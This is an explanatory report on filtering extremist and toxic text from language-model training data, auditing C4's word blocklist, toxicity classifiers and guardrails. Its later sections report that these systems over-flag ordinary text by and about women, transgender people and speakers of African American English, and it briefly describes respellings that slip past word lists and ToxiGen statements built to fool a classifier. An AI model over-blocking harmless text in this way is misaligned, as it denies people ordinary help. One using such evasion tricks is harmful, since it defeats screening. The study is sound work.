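# Whether language models should be trained on the extremist text they must later recognize and refuse

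## How web text is filtered, and what models must later do with extremist text

Large language models learn to write by predicting text, most of which comes from the web. The web includes neo-Nazi forums, terrorist manifestos and much ordinary abuse, so developers usually filter it before training, partly so that the model will not produce such writing itself. People still bring this kind of writing to the finished model. Moderators ask for help spotting it, teachers ask what it means, and occasionally someone asks the model to write more of it, which it should decline to do.

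Suppose a moderator shows a model a cheerful post inviting young men to a hiking weekend and asks whether it is neo-Nazi recruitment. The post contains no slurs or threats, but the club's name ends in 88. To give a useful answer, the model needs to know that 88 is code for "Heil Hitler" (H is the eighth letter of the alphabet) and that many people put a birth year in a name. It could have learned this from an encyclopedia article on hate symbols, news reports, or posts by people who use the code, but a filter may have removed any of these from its training data.

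### From pretraining to refusal

Developers build a language model in stages. Pretraining is the first and often uses the most data and compute, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). In this stage, the model learns to predict how each passage in a very large corpus continues. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given the first half of a recipe, it writes the second half, and it often does the same with a racist joke. Developers have not yet trained it to answer questions or refuse them.

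In post-training, developers train the base model further, for instance on sample conversations and on ratings of its answers, until it behaves as an assistant. At this stage it normally learns to refuse some requests, which is different from being unable to fulfill them. A model trained on thousands of pages of neo-Nazi writing may decline every request for it and still retain the material, while a model that has never seen any may comply but produce a feeble imitation. Many deployed systems also use a guardrail, a separate model that flags unsafe prompts and outputs.

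The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) places filtering in the collection and cleaning of raw data, before pretraining. A developer who later regrets using a filter has to train the model on the text it removed.

### Extremist, hateful, toxic, obscene

People use the words "extremist", "hateful", "toxic" and "obscene" loosely, but this section distinguishes them. Extremist text promotes an ideology of hatred or violence against a group, whether or not its wording is crude. Hateful text attacks people for a characteristic such as race or religion. Toxic text is whatever a classifier or human rater judges rude, hateful or abusive. Obscene text is sexual or profane.

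"Toxic," "obscene," "hateful" and "extremist" are different labels. A film review that calls the director a talentless idiot is toxic, but not hateful or extremist. A man swearing at his broken boiler is obscene but harms nobody. A calm, footnoted essay arguing that a country must expel a religious minority to survive is extremist, even if it contains no rude words. Context can also make a label wrong. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) found many uses of "bitch" in a set of historical newspapers, all referring to a female dog or another animal.

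Most experiments on filtering measure toxicity because existing tools can score it easily. But *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open corpus of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), notes that toxicity has no single definition and that annotators' beliefs affect what they label toxic.

Arnett and colleagues built a scale that comes closer to measuring extremism. They rated texts from 0 to 3 for violence and for bias against groups, under a rule to disregard slurs. A text that objectively mentions a stereotype or a violent act gets a 0, while one that openly promotes hatred, calls for violence, or argues persuasively for a stereotype gets a 3. On that scale, the polite essay on expulsion belongs near the top and the encyclopedia article on hate symbols at the bottom, whereas a toxicity score could easily reverse that order.

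### Eight families of filter

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) reviews 55 technical reports on English-language models and sorts what developers do about harmful text into eight families. A further group of reports, including GPT-4's, mentions no filter for harmful text.

| Family | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted sources | Developers train only on collections that researchers already accept | Google's BERT: Wikipedia and a corpus of books |
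| Seeding | A simple rule picks pages from the web | OpenWebText: pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes |
| Quality classifier | A model drops pages that look too unlike a reference set | OpenAI's GPT-3: reference set of Wikipedia, web pages and books |
| Toxicity classifier | A model scores text and drops the high scorers | The Pile, an open corpus |
| Word rules | A word list or other rule drops matching text | C4, Google's web corpus |
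| Website blocklist | Developers drop everything from listed sites | Falcon, an open model |
| Human review | People choose sites, or write and label examples | BLOOM, an open multilingual model |
| Internal policy | The developer applies its own safety rules | Google's Gemini |

Only some of these filters target hate. A quality classifier selects prose that resembles Wikipedia or pages from popular links, so fluent propaganda can pass. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested this on web sentences that name people. A quality classifier modelled on OpenWebText removed 45% of the sentences but kept 69.3% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. Toxicity classifiers do target hate, but they often flag different sentences. One classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that another, widely used one had flagged.

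Website blocklists tend to focus on pornography and spam. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a list of 4.6 million banned domains, covering adult sites, sites that may harm users, and sites with little useful text, such as file hosts. The Falcon team screened adult material by web address because filters based on page content tended to remove too much text by minorities and too many legal and medical pages.

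In practice, developers combine several kinds of filter. The pipeline in *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, began with 252.6 billion web documents. It first applied a blocklist for spam and adult sites, then rules on length, symbols, repetition and language, which together left 38.8 billion documents. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, which the team sorted into 24 topics and, within each topic, 20 tiers of quality. Most web pages therefore drop out of a corpus for reasons unrelated to hatred, and an extremist page, or a page explaining one, may be removed because it was short, repetitive or badly written.

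### How a score becomes a removal

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) describes every such filter as having two parts. A scoring function gives each piece of text a number, and a selection rule uses that number to decide whether to keep the text. With a toxicity classifier, the rule is usually to remove a text when its score *s* is above a threshold *t*, so lowering *t* removes more text.

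The amount of text a filter removes depends heavily on the threshold *t*. The Dolma team trained two small classifiers, one for "hate" and one for sexual or otherwise "NSFW" content, ran them on every sentence, and compared two thresholds. At 0.4, the filters removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the content. At 0.0004, which catches even slightly suspect sentences, they removed between 29.1% and 34.9%. A sentence that scores 0.2, for example, is removed only at the lower threshold. Small test models trained on the more heavily filtered text generally did better on standard benchmarks, but the team chose 0.4 because the lower threshold would have left them short of text.

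The best-known scorer is the Perspective API, a free online service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run since 2017. It returns a number between 0 and 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make people leave a discussion. That definition suits a newspaper's comment section but doesn't cover ideology. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service, including 29 in which researchers filtered training text with it and 61 in which they evaluated models with it. The service's last day will be December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw is offering no direct help with moving to another tool.

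Researchers disagree about what a Perspective score means. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, read it as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw scaled the scores on a sample in which half the texts were toxic, a higher share than in any real corpus. If a score of 0.7 means a true 70% chance of toxicity in that sample, and web pages resemble the sample except that only 2% are toxic, then by Bayes's rule the odds that a page with that score is toxic are (0.7/0.3) × (0.02/0.98), or about 0.05. Roughly one in twenty such pages would be toxic, so a filter set at that score would mostly remove harmless pages.

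Researchers also use different toxicity thresholds. Gehman and colleagues call a text toxic from 0.5, and Stranisci and Hardmeier removed sentences from 0.8. A filter set at 0.8 can miss extremist text, as shown by two documents that Gehman and colleagues found in the training data of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. One, from a pro-Trump forum that Reddit had restricted, insults Melania Trump's accent and intelligence. It scored 0.84, so the filter would delete it. The other, from a white-nationalist forum that Reddit had banned, rails against "anti White" media and Muslim terrorists "slaughtering our people". It scored 0.61, so the filter would keep it.

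These two examples are weak evidence on their own, but they fit a wider pattern. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate, which depends on background knowledge, and tends to score counter-speech (replies that contest hateful speech) as hateful. Filtering a corpus this way could remove rebuttals of racism while leaving politely worded racism in. Perspective is often used to evaluate the finished model too, in which case its scores can't be used to detect the filter's mistakes.

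### Two test sets

RealToxicityPrompts tests what a model writes when nobody has asked for anything hateful. Gehman and colleagues took about 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the Perspective scale, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts are toxic. The model continues each prompt 25 times, and Perspective scores the results. GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 for about half of the non-toxic prompts and 87% of the toxic ones. All five models in the study also produced toxic text within 100 attempts when given no prompt.

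These figures concern toxicity, and they depend on which version of Perspective produced them. Jigsaw retrained the service without numbering its versions. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers later rescored the prompts, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A model tested in 2023 could therefore appear less toxic than one tested in 2020 even if the two behaved identically.

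*ToxiGen* tests detection and comes closer to extremist text. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half meant as toxic and half as benign. They gave the model sample sentences to imitate, and for some statements they also steered its word choices to fool a toxicity classifier. Of the statements, 98.2% contain no slurs or profanity. The paper gives examples of subtle hate that classifiers pass as harmless, such as a remark that a group was "bred to be good at sports and entertainment", and of harmless sentences that they flag, such as "child abuse is wrong, racism is wrong, sexism is wrong".

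ToxiGen's weak point is its labels, which mark a statement as toxic if its prompt was toxic, regardless of what GPT-3 wrote. In a small check, human raters agreed with the toxic label for about two thirds of the ordinarily generated statements and only 40% of those generated to fool the classifier. The raters classified nearly all the statements they found toxic as hate speech, which can't be said of the toxic text in RealToxicityPrompts. But ToxiGen's single-sentence stereotypes are very different from a manifesto or a coded invitation.

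### What the model must do, and three ways to get there

"Safe" covers five abilities here, and a model can have one without the others. A safe model should detect extremist text, explain to a moderator or a parent what the 88 stands for and why the post might be a lure, answer with counter-speech that a reader might listen to, refuse requests for propaganda, and avoid writing propaganda unprompted. RealToxicityPrompts measures only the last of these, using toxicity as a proxy for extremism. A model that refuses everything to do with Nazis would pass that test but could not explain the post to the moderator.

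One position is that developers should remove extremist text before pretraining. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites emerging research that builds strong safeguards against harmful capabilities and tendencies by carefully choosing pretraining data, though it discusses harm in general rather than extremist writing. Arnett and colleagues argue that safety for open models, which anyone can download, has to start with the data, because the developer cannot place a guardrail between the model and its user, and others can quickly undo its safety training.

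The opposite position is to keep the text and rely on post-training to teach the model when to refuse. Because filtering has drawbacks, Albalak and colleagues suggest studying whether developers could reduce toxic behavior at later stages instead. Stranisci and Hardmeier see the field already moving that way and criticize the trend as disengagement. For the moderator, keeping the text is attractive because the model has at least been trained on what it must recognize.

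Arnett and colleagues keep toxic text but alter it. They attach a content warning to mildly toxic passages and have a model rewrite the worst ones. They work with old books and newspapers in the public domain, and the supply is too limited to discard much of it. The model being trained can still learn from the original wording of a passage with a warning, but a rewrite may keep the subject and lose the phrasing that a moderator needs the model to know.

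Much of the disagreement is about whether a model can learn to recognize extremist writing from text about it. If encyclopedias, court records and journalism are enough, a developer can delete the extremist forums and lose little, as long as the filter keeps the encyclopedias. Otherwise, each deleted forum makes it a little harder for the model to interpret a message like the hiking invitation.

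## The C4 word blocklist and what it removed

C4, short for Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a collection of English web pages that Google engineers assembled in 2019 to train a language model called T5. One of their filters removed any page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. The engineers published their method, so other researchers could rebuild the corpus with and without the list and compare the results. The list consists mostly of obscenities and slurs, so it is more relevant to toxic and sexual text than to extremism. Researchers can learn about extremist text mainly from the pages the list missed.

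### One month of the web

The raw text for C4 came from Common Crawl, a small nonprofit whose free archive of the web goes back to 2008, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024). In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) started from the April 2019 crawl. A month of Common Crawl holds about 20 terabytes of text, most of it menus, error messages, duplicates and gibberish.

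The team kept only lines that had at least three words and ended in a period, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. It dropped pages with fewer than five sentences, pages with the placeholder text "lorem ipsum", and pages with a curly bracket, which usually meant computer code. It kept one copy of any three-sentence passage that appeared more than once. The team also removed pages that a language detector did not classify as English with at least 99% confidence. Finally, it removed every page containing any word on a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words".

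The rules other than the word list don't screen for offensiveness, but they do favor edited prose. They keep an essay written in full sentences, whatever its viewpoint, and remove a page of short, unpunctuated messages, even if the messages are about gardening.

Code for a Dutch corpus, hosted on Hugging Face, shows how such a word rule can work. The program lowercases the page, searches for any listed word as a whole word, and discards the page at the first match. A list containing "sex" would therefore not remove a page for the word "Essex". The program runs this check before it strips out menus and fragments, so one listed word in a reader's comment can cause it to discard the whole article above.

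### A list made for autocomplete

The word list came from Shutterstock, a stock-photo company whose engineers wanted to keep certain words out of its autocomplete search suggestions. Shutterstock calls the choice of words subjective in the accompanying note, *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, and says its engineers asked, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?"

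That is a sensible question for autocomplete, where mistakes do little harm. If the list wrongly includes a medical term, the customer can type the rest of the word and still find the picture. Others have used the list for similarly small jobs. A GitHub page lists a company that uses it to keep offensive words out of polls and a tool that uses it to flag profanity in OpenStreetMap edits. But when the list is used to filter a training corpus, the same mistake removes every page that contains the medical term.

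Google's engineers knew the list was crude. Orr (2023), in *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, reports a July 2022 interview with one of C4's creators, who said that none of the nine engineers working on T5 was "the dataset person". They were reluctant to define harmful web content themselves, and Google would not have let them release an exclusion list of their own. Using a public list avoided both problems. The creator called it "the best bad option" and said that the loss of text by and about marginalized people was "somewhat expected but not intended". This is one person's recollection three years later, but it is consistent with the published recipe, which describes the word list in a single line.

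Google's lawyers also stopped the team from releasing the corpus, so the team released the code instead. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI later ran the code and posted the result. Other developers then trained models on C4, which the word list had already filtered. C4 made up 15% of the pretraining data for LLaMA, Meta's 2023 model, according to Gizmodo's *Meta's AI Is Partially Trained on Breitbart and Russia Today, Study Finds*, and 12.5% of the data for LaMDA, the Google model behind its Bard chatbot.

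### Why long pages suffered most

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) is the main audit of the list. Dodge, Sap and colleagues produced three versions of the corpus: one with every page identified as English, one with all the cleaning rules applied except the word list, and the full C4. The last column and the last row of this table are derived from their counts.

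| Version | Pages | Tokens | Tokens per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| English pages, uncleaned | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion | about 1,270 |
| All rules except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion | about 500 |
| All rules (C4) | 365 million | 156 billion | about 430 |
| Removed by the word list alone | 30 million | 42 billion | about 1,400 |

The word list removed few pages compared with the other rules, but it still removed about 8% of the pages that had passed all the others. These pages held 21% of the remaining tokens and were, on average, more than three times as long as the pages it kept.

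Part of the explanation is chance. If every word on a page has the same small probability *p* of being a listed one, a page of *n* words survives with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in 10,000, the rule would remove 4% of 400-word pages and 33% of 4,000-word pages, even though listed words are equally frequent in both. Real swearing comes in clusters, so these numbers are only illustrative. Still, a rule that removes any page containing a listed word is more likely to remove long pages, such as court judgments and forum threads, than short ones, such as product descriptions. A rule based on the number of listed words per thousand would not have this bias.

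Removing these pages also affected T5's vocabulary, the fixed set of pieces into which the model splits text. Google built the English part of that vocabulary from the filtered pages. Dodge and colleagues note that, as a result, it has no piece for "sex", so T5 splits the word into "s" and "ex".

### What the removed pages were about

Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 removed pages and used an algorithm to group them into 50 clusters by the words they contained. Words that were frequent on a page and rare elsewhere counted for more. Sixteen clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming or infant care.

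Pornography, the list's most obvious target, was a minority of what it removed, but the other 69% of removals weren't necessarily mistakes. Some of the remaining clusters consisted of hate speech, though Dodge and colleagues don't say how large those were. A cluster's keywords also don't reliably show what any single page in it contains, since a page full of medical words may be an advertisement for sex pills.

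The legal and political pages matter most for a model that must later recognize extremism. Courts, reporters and historians quote slurs to record who used them. A word match can't distinguish quoting a slur from using it, so the blocklist removes a court judgment that repeats what a defendant shouted during an assault, just as it removes a post by the defendant. The audit did not count such pages, and nobody knows how many of the 30 million were of this kind.

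Dodge and colleagues next asked whether pages that mention particular groups were likelier to disappear. They searched for 22 identity terms covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each term and removal:

PMI = log [ P(mention and removal) / (P(mention) × P(removal)) ]

The fraction compares how often the two events occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. It equals the removal rate among pages with the term divided by the removal rate among all pages. If the list removes 8% of pages overall and 8% of those with a given term, the PMI is log 1, or zero. If it instead removes 40% of the pages with the term, the PMI is log 5, or about 1.6.

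The terms for sexual orientation ("lesbian", "gay", "bisexual", "homosexual" and "heterosexual") scored highest, above the racial and ethnic terms. A high score doesn't prove the removals were wrong, because pornographic sites use several of these words as categories. Dodge and colleagues therefore read a sample of 50 removed pages. In that sample, 22% of the pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

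These samples are small. Even with 50 pages for each word, as the percentages suggest, sampling error would allow true shares of roughly 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and 24% to 50% for "gay". Most of the removals were correct by the list's own standard, and the pages about gay people that stayed in C4 were probably less pornographic on average than the original set. But the list also removed a good deal of ordinary writing about gay people's lives, and a model needs training on some of that writing to distinguish insults from descriptions.

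### Whose English disappeared

The widest gap was between dialects. African American English (AAE) is a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary, spoken mainly by Black Americans. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (Blodgett and O'Connor, 2017) points out that not all African Americans speak it and some of its speakers are not African American.

Dodge and colleagues couldn't know who had written each page and thought it ethically questionable to guess, so they estimated the page's dialect instead. They used a model from Blodgett, Green and O'Connor's *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). The model learned from 60 million tweets that had locations attached but no dialect labels, by linking the words in them to census figures on race and ethnicity for the places they came from. For a new text, it gives the probabilities that the English is African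 American, Hispanic-aligned, White-aligned or other, and Dodge and colleagues assigned each page to the most likely category.

The word list removed 42% of the pages labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned, compared with 6.2% of White-aligned pages and 7.2% of the rest. In the finished C4, 97.8% of pages were White-aligned, 0.09% Hispanic-aligned and 0.07% African American English.

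One likely cause is that the list includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed. Dodge and colleagues cite research in which people found it less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one, but the filter matches words regardless of who uses them. (Toxicity classifiers also tend to flag AAE.) Hip-hop lyrics may also contribute. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, found that nearly 15% of the AAE-labelled pages overlapped substantially with such lyrics before the word list was applied, and 12% did afterward.

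Deas and colleagues also recounted the AAE pages and found 447,032 without the word list and 280,604 with it, a drop of 37%. That is close to the original 42%, but they used the same dialect model to label the pages, so the recount can't show whether the labels are right.

Their other check suggests that many labels are wrong. Three native speakers of AAE with training in linguistics read a sample of the labelled texts. They found recognizable features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts to which the model gave a 50% to 60% probability of being AAE, but in only 23% of those above 90%, so the model did worse where it was most confident. Many of the mislabelled pages were lists of search terms or of performers' names, such as Lil Wayne, which resemble the vocabulary of the tweets but aren't anyone's speech.

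The 42% removal rate therefore applies to pages whose words resemble tweets from Black neighborhoods, and the rate for genuine AAE could be higher or lower. The White-aligned category covers nearly the whole web, including patents and encyclopedia articles without swear words, so some of the gap in removal rates may reflect the difference between casual and formal writing. Comparing only forum posts from each category would have separated the effect of dialect from that of formality, but the audit compares all pages at once.

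Grammar provides better evidence that real AAE was lost. Deas and colleagues ran a separate detector for 17 constructions, such as "he be driving" for a habitual action and "he at home" without "is". All 17 were less frequent after the word list was applied, and the missing "is", which had been the most common, became far rarer. They looked for these constructions only in pages that the tweet-based model had rated at least 30% likely to be AAE, so this evidence is not fully independent of that model. But mislabelled pages such as lists of rappers' names can't explain the drop, because they contain no sentences that could be missing an "is".

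Whatever the true rate, AAE was scarce before the word list was applied. Even by the generous labels, it made up about one in 880 pages without the list and one in 1,300 with it. Dropping the list would have restored about 166,000 AAE pages to a corpus of hundreds of millions. Earlier steps may have removed more. Blodgett and colleagues found that language-identification tools did worse on AAE-like tweets than on tweets associated with white speakers, and C4 required 99% certainty that a page was English. Neither audit counts the AAE pages lost at that step.

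Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on such a corpus to perform poorly on text from and about minorities. That is plausible, but they did not train models on the two versions to find out.

### What the list let through

In April 2023, the *Washington Post* published an analysis of the websites in C4. Two of its journalists describe the work in Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources that make AI chatbots sound so smart*. They began with the 1,000 largest sites, found they supplied only 8% of the tokens, and asked the Allen Institute for the full list of 15.7 million sites. They ranked the sites by tokens and worked with a web-analytics firm to sort about two thirds of them into categories.

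Gizmodo reports that Stormfront, a white-supremacist site, ranked 27,505th. Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment campaigns, supplied about 60,000 tokens, or 0.00004% of the total. Orr says the analysis also found sites associated with the QAnon conspiracy theory and with anti-trans views. Breitbart and Russia Today were among the top 200 sites, but partisan news and state propaganda are not in themselves extremist text, and no word list would be expected to catch them.

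Stormfront ranked 27,505th among the sites in C4, which gives a rough idea of how much of its text was included. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) found his own blog in 106,649th place with 189,767 tokens, so Stormfront must have supplied at least that many. More than 27,000 sites supplied at least as much as Stormfront, so it supplied at most 1/27,505 of the corpus, or about 5.7 million tokens. That is the length of one to a few dozen long novels. Stormfront's text made up at most 0.004% of C4, but enough to put the site in the top 0.2% by size. A website blocklist that included Stormfront's address would have kept all of it out.

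The *Post*'s analysis counts text by site without assessing individual pages, so some of those tokens may be harmless. It also covers only what remained in C4, so it doesn't show how many Stormfront pages the list removed. The remaining pages should be the forum's more polite ones, without any listed words. A model trained on C4 would have had little chance to learn slurs from these pages but a better chance to learn the forum's arguments.

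Ideological prose passes because it doesn't need the words on the list. As Dodge and colleagues observe, people can express hatred without any negative keyword, for instance through innuendo. White supremacists often write with little profanity, and the polite essay on expulsion could make its case using only words like "demographics", "heritage" and "tradition". It also has full sentences and proper punctuation, so it is more likely than a burst of abuse to pass C4's other rules. A word list could catch the neo-Nazi hiking invitation only by including the number 88, which would also remove many pages that mention a piano's 88 keys.

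The blocklist is more likely to remove an article explaining the 88. According to Orr, "swastika" is on the list, so the rule should have removed any guide to hate symbols that used the word, along with many histories of Nazi Germany. Yet the *Post*'s journalists got 72,000 results when they searched the corpus for "swastika". Neither Orr nor Storybench explains the discrepancy, so it is unclear how thoroughly the filter worked on this word. If it worked as described, it removed pages that used the word to warn about recruitment posts while keeping recruitment posts that avoided it.

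Writers can also evade the list by respelling words. Deas and colleagues found listed words in the filtered corpus under spellings such as "fuk", or with asterisks in place of letters. Their annotators judged 28.9% of the AAE texts they rated from the filtered corpus inappropriate for a model to write, and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes. Both shares were higher without the word list, so the list did remove some of the text it was meant to. But the size of that benefit is hard to judge, because the annotators agreed little on what was inappropriate and no better than chance on what was a stereotype.

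Prejudice can also be spread across pages that nobody would think to block. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mention "Jewish" or "Arab", and found that 73.2% were positive near "Jewish" and 65.7% near "Arab". They then tested UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on T5, with questions that give no basis for an answer. One describes an Arab woman and a Jewish woman taking classes together and asks which was a bad driver. Across 294,000 such questions about 15 ethnicities, the model's answers were among the most favorable for "Jewish" and the least favorable for "Arab". Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the corpus caused the model's bias. The gap in C4 was 4.5 percentage points in *New York Times* articles, but there was no gap in Al Jazeera articles. A word list can't change that difference, and Dodge and colleagues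 advise developers not to use one on web text.

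## Whether newer filters and safety classifiers remove fewer minority voices

A toxicity classifier scores a whole sentence, whereas C4's word list searches for single words. The classifier could therefore, in principle, keep a court judgment that quotes a slur, or a friendly greeting that contains one. But it is trained on examples that people have labelled, and if those people misread a dialect, its scores will reproduce their errors.

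*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that the Perspective API gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and the African American English equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", a score of 95%.

Sap and colleagues looked for the source of such scores in two collections of labelled tweets that researchers often used to train classifiers. In one, paid online workers had sorted about 25,000 tweets into hate speech, offensive and neither. The workers were more likely to label a tweet offensive the more its words resembled AAE (a correlation of 0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation with the "hate speech" label was close to zero, so the workers seem to have reacted to apparent rudeness rather than hatred.

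A classifier trained on these tweets wrongly labelled 46.3% of the inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the inoffensive White-aligned ones. Its overall accuracy could be higher on AAE tweets (94.3% against 87.5%) only because the workers had labelled at most about one in eight of the AAE test tweets as inoffensive. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed the higher false positive rate on AAE tweets.

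These dialect labels came from the same tweet-based model that Dodge and colleagues later applied to C4, but the result doesn't depend on that model alone. Sap and colleagues also ran the classifier on tweets from people who had stated their race. On average, it gave tweets by African American users a 20.0% probability of being offensive, and tweets by white users 13.5%. Interpreting that gap as bias requires assuming, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge, that neither group's tweets are more toxic on average.

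Part of the problem is what annotators know about the writer. Sap and colleagues had workers rate 1,351 tweets under different instructions. When workers saw only the text, they said 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. The figure fell to 33.1% when the instructions also gave the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% when Sap and colleagues asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced.

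Toxicity labels also depend on annotators' beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), 641 people rated 15 posts, and those with more conservative views tended to rate African American English (AAE) as more toxic. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites another finding from the same research, that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated AAE as more toxic and anti-Black language as less toxic. A filter trained on these people's labels would tend to delete Black people's ordinary speech and keep racist arguments about Black people.

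### Sentences that name women

Filters can also remove text about a group, regardless of who wrote it. Stranisci and Hardmeier measured this with five samples of web pages from August 2024, each containing about 103,000 English documents. They searched for named people, looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, and ran seven filters on the text. In their results, "post-colonial" includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the percentage of mentions each filter removed.

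| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Profanity-check, used on The Pile | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Quality classifier modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
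| Quality classifier modelled on OpenWebText | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

All three toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% of the mentions of each group, so they removed far fewer mentions of women than the word list did. But two of them had a larger relative gap between women and men. Dolma's classifier removed mentions of Western women three times as often as mentions of Western men, while for the word list the ratio was less than two. Perspective's gap, about four mentions per sample, is too small to matter.

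Pornography explains some of the difference. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed, but it isn't among the most common for Western women in the full samples. Other removals are plain mistakes, such as those caused by "married to" and "of white", two of the five entries that most often triggered the slur list.

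Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering for harm systematically makes women scarcer in training data. Their figures support a decrease but suggest that it is small. Women accounted for 21.5% of mentions before any filtering and 21.2% after the word-list filter (calculated from their table). The OpenWebText quality filter would raise women's share to 24.7%, because it removed a larger proportion of the mentions of men. Most of the imbalance existed before any of these filters ran, either on the web or in Wikidata's coverage of it.

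The benchmark also flags single sentences, whereas C4's rule deleted the whole page, so the benchmark understates how much the word list removed. Dolma's classifier works sentence by sentence, so a swear word in a reader's comment shouldn't make it remove the whole article.

### Prose that looks educational

The benchmark covers people well known enough to be in Wikidata and doesn't identify who wrote the text. Deas and colleagues ran the broadest test of how newer filters treat dialect, applying 16 language, toxicity and quality filters to web pages labelled as AAE and an equal number labelled as White-aligned. Thirteen of the 16 gave the AAE pages worse scores on average. Two of the three exceptions were quality filters whose reference texts included Wikipedia.

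This evidence is weaker than it seems. The test used only pages to which the tweet-based model gave at least an 80% probability of being AAE, the range in which its labels were least reliable on C4. Many of the pages that the 13 filters marked down may therefore not have been AAE. Average scores also don't show how many pages a filter would remove at a given threshold.

Deas and colleagues also tested the filters on transcripts of real conversations between AAE speakers. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts better than tweets or hip-hop lyrics, so the grammar of AAE may count against a text less than the slang and spelling of its online forms. They had no transcripts of white speakers for comparison.

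Their count of AAE in finished corpora suggests that a different kind of filter, one that selects for educational content, disproportionately removes AAE. By the same imperfect labels, AAE makes up 0.07% of documents in C4 and 0.12% in Dolma, which used a toxicity classifier on its web pages but also includes Reddit posts. It makes up about 0.03% of FineWeb, a large web corpus from 2024, but only 0.0009%, or roughly one document in 113,000, of FineWeb-Edu, a version restricted to highly educational pages.

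FineWeb-Edu's filter selected pages for educational value, and casual writing in any dialect would score badly. But it removed far more of the AAE than the word list did, which removed 37% to 42% of the pages labelled as AAE. A developer could replace the word list with a perfectly fair toxicity classifier and still lose nearly all the AAE by then filtering for educational value.

### Seven systems on the same sentences

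Guardrails can repeat a filter's mistakes once the model is in use. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) compared four filters with three guardrails on web sentences that mention a gender or a place of origin. The filters were C4's word list, the Hatebase slur list, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, which was trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The guardrails were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which came from academic safety research. The table shows the percentage of sentences about each group that each system flagged.

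| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 99.3 |
| Hatebase | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 98.7 |

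The paper concludes that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalized groups, but its figures are mixed. The word list and the guardrails flagged transgender people and women more often. Hatebase and Dolma's classifier flagged transgender people slightly less often than cisgender people. Llama Guard and MD-Judge flagged non-binary people (18.9% and 23.8%) less often than men.

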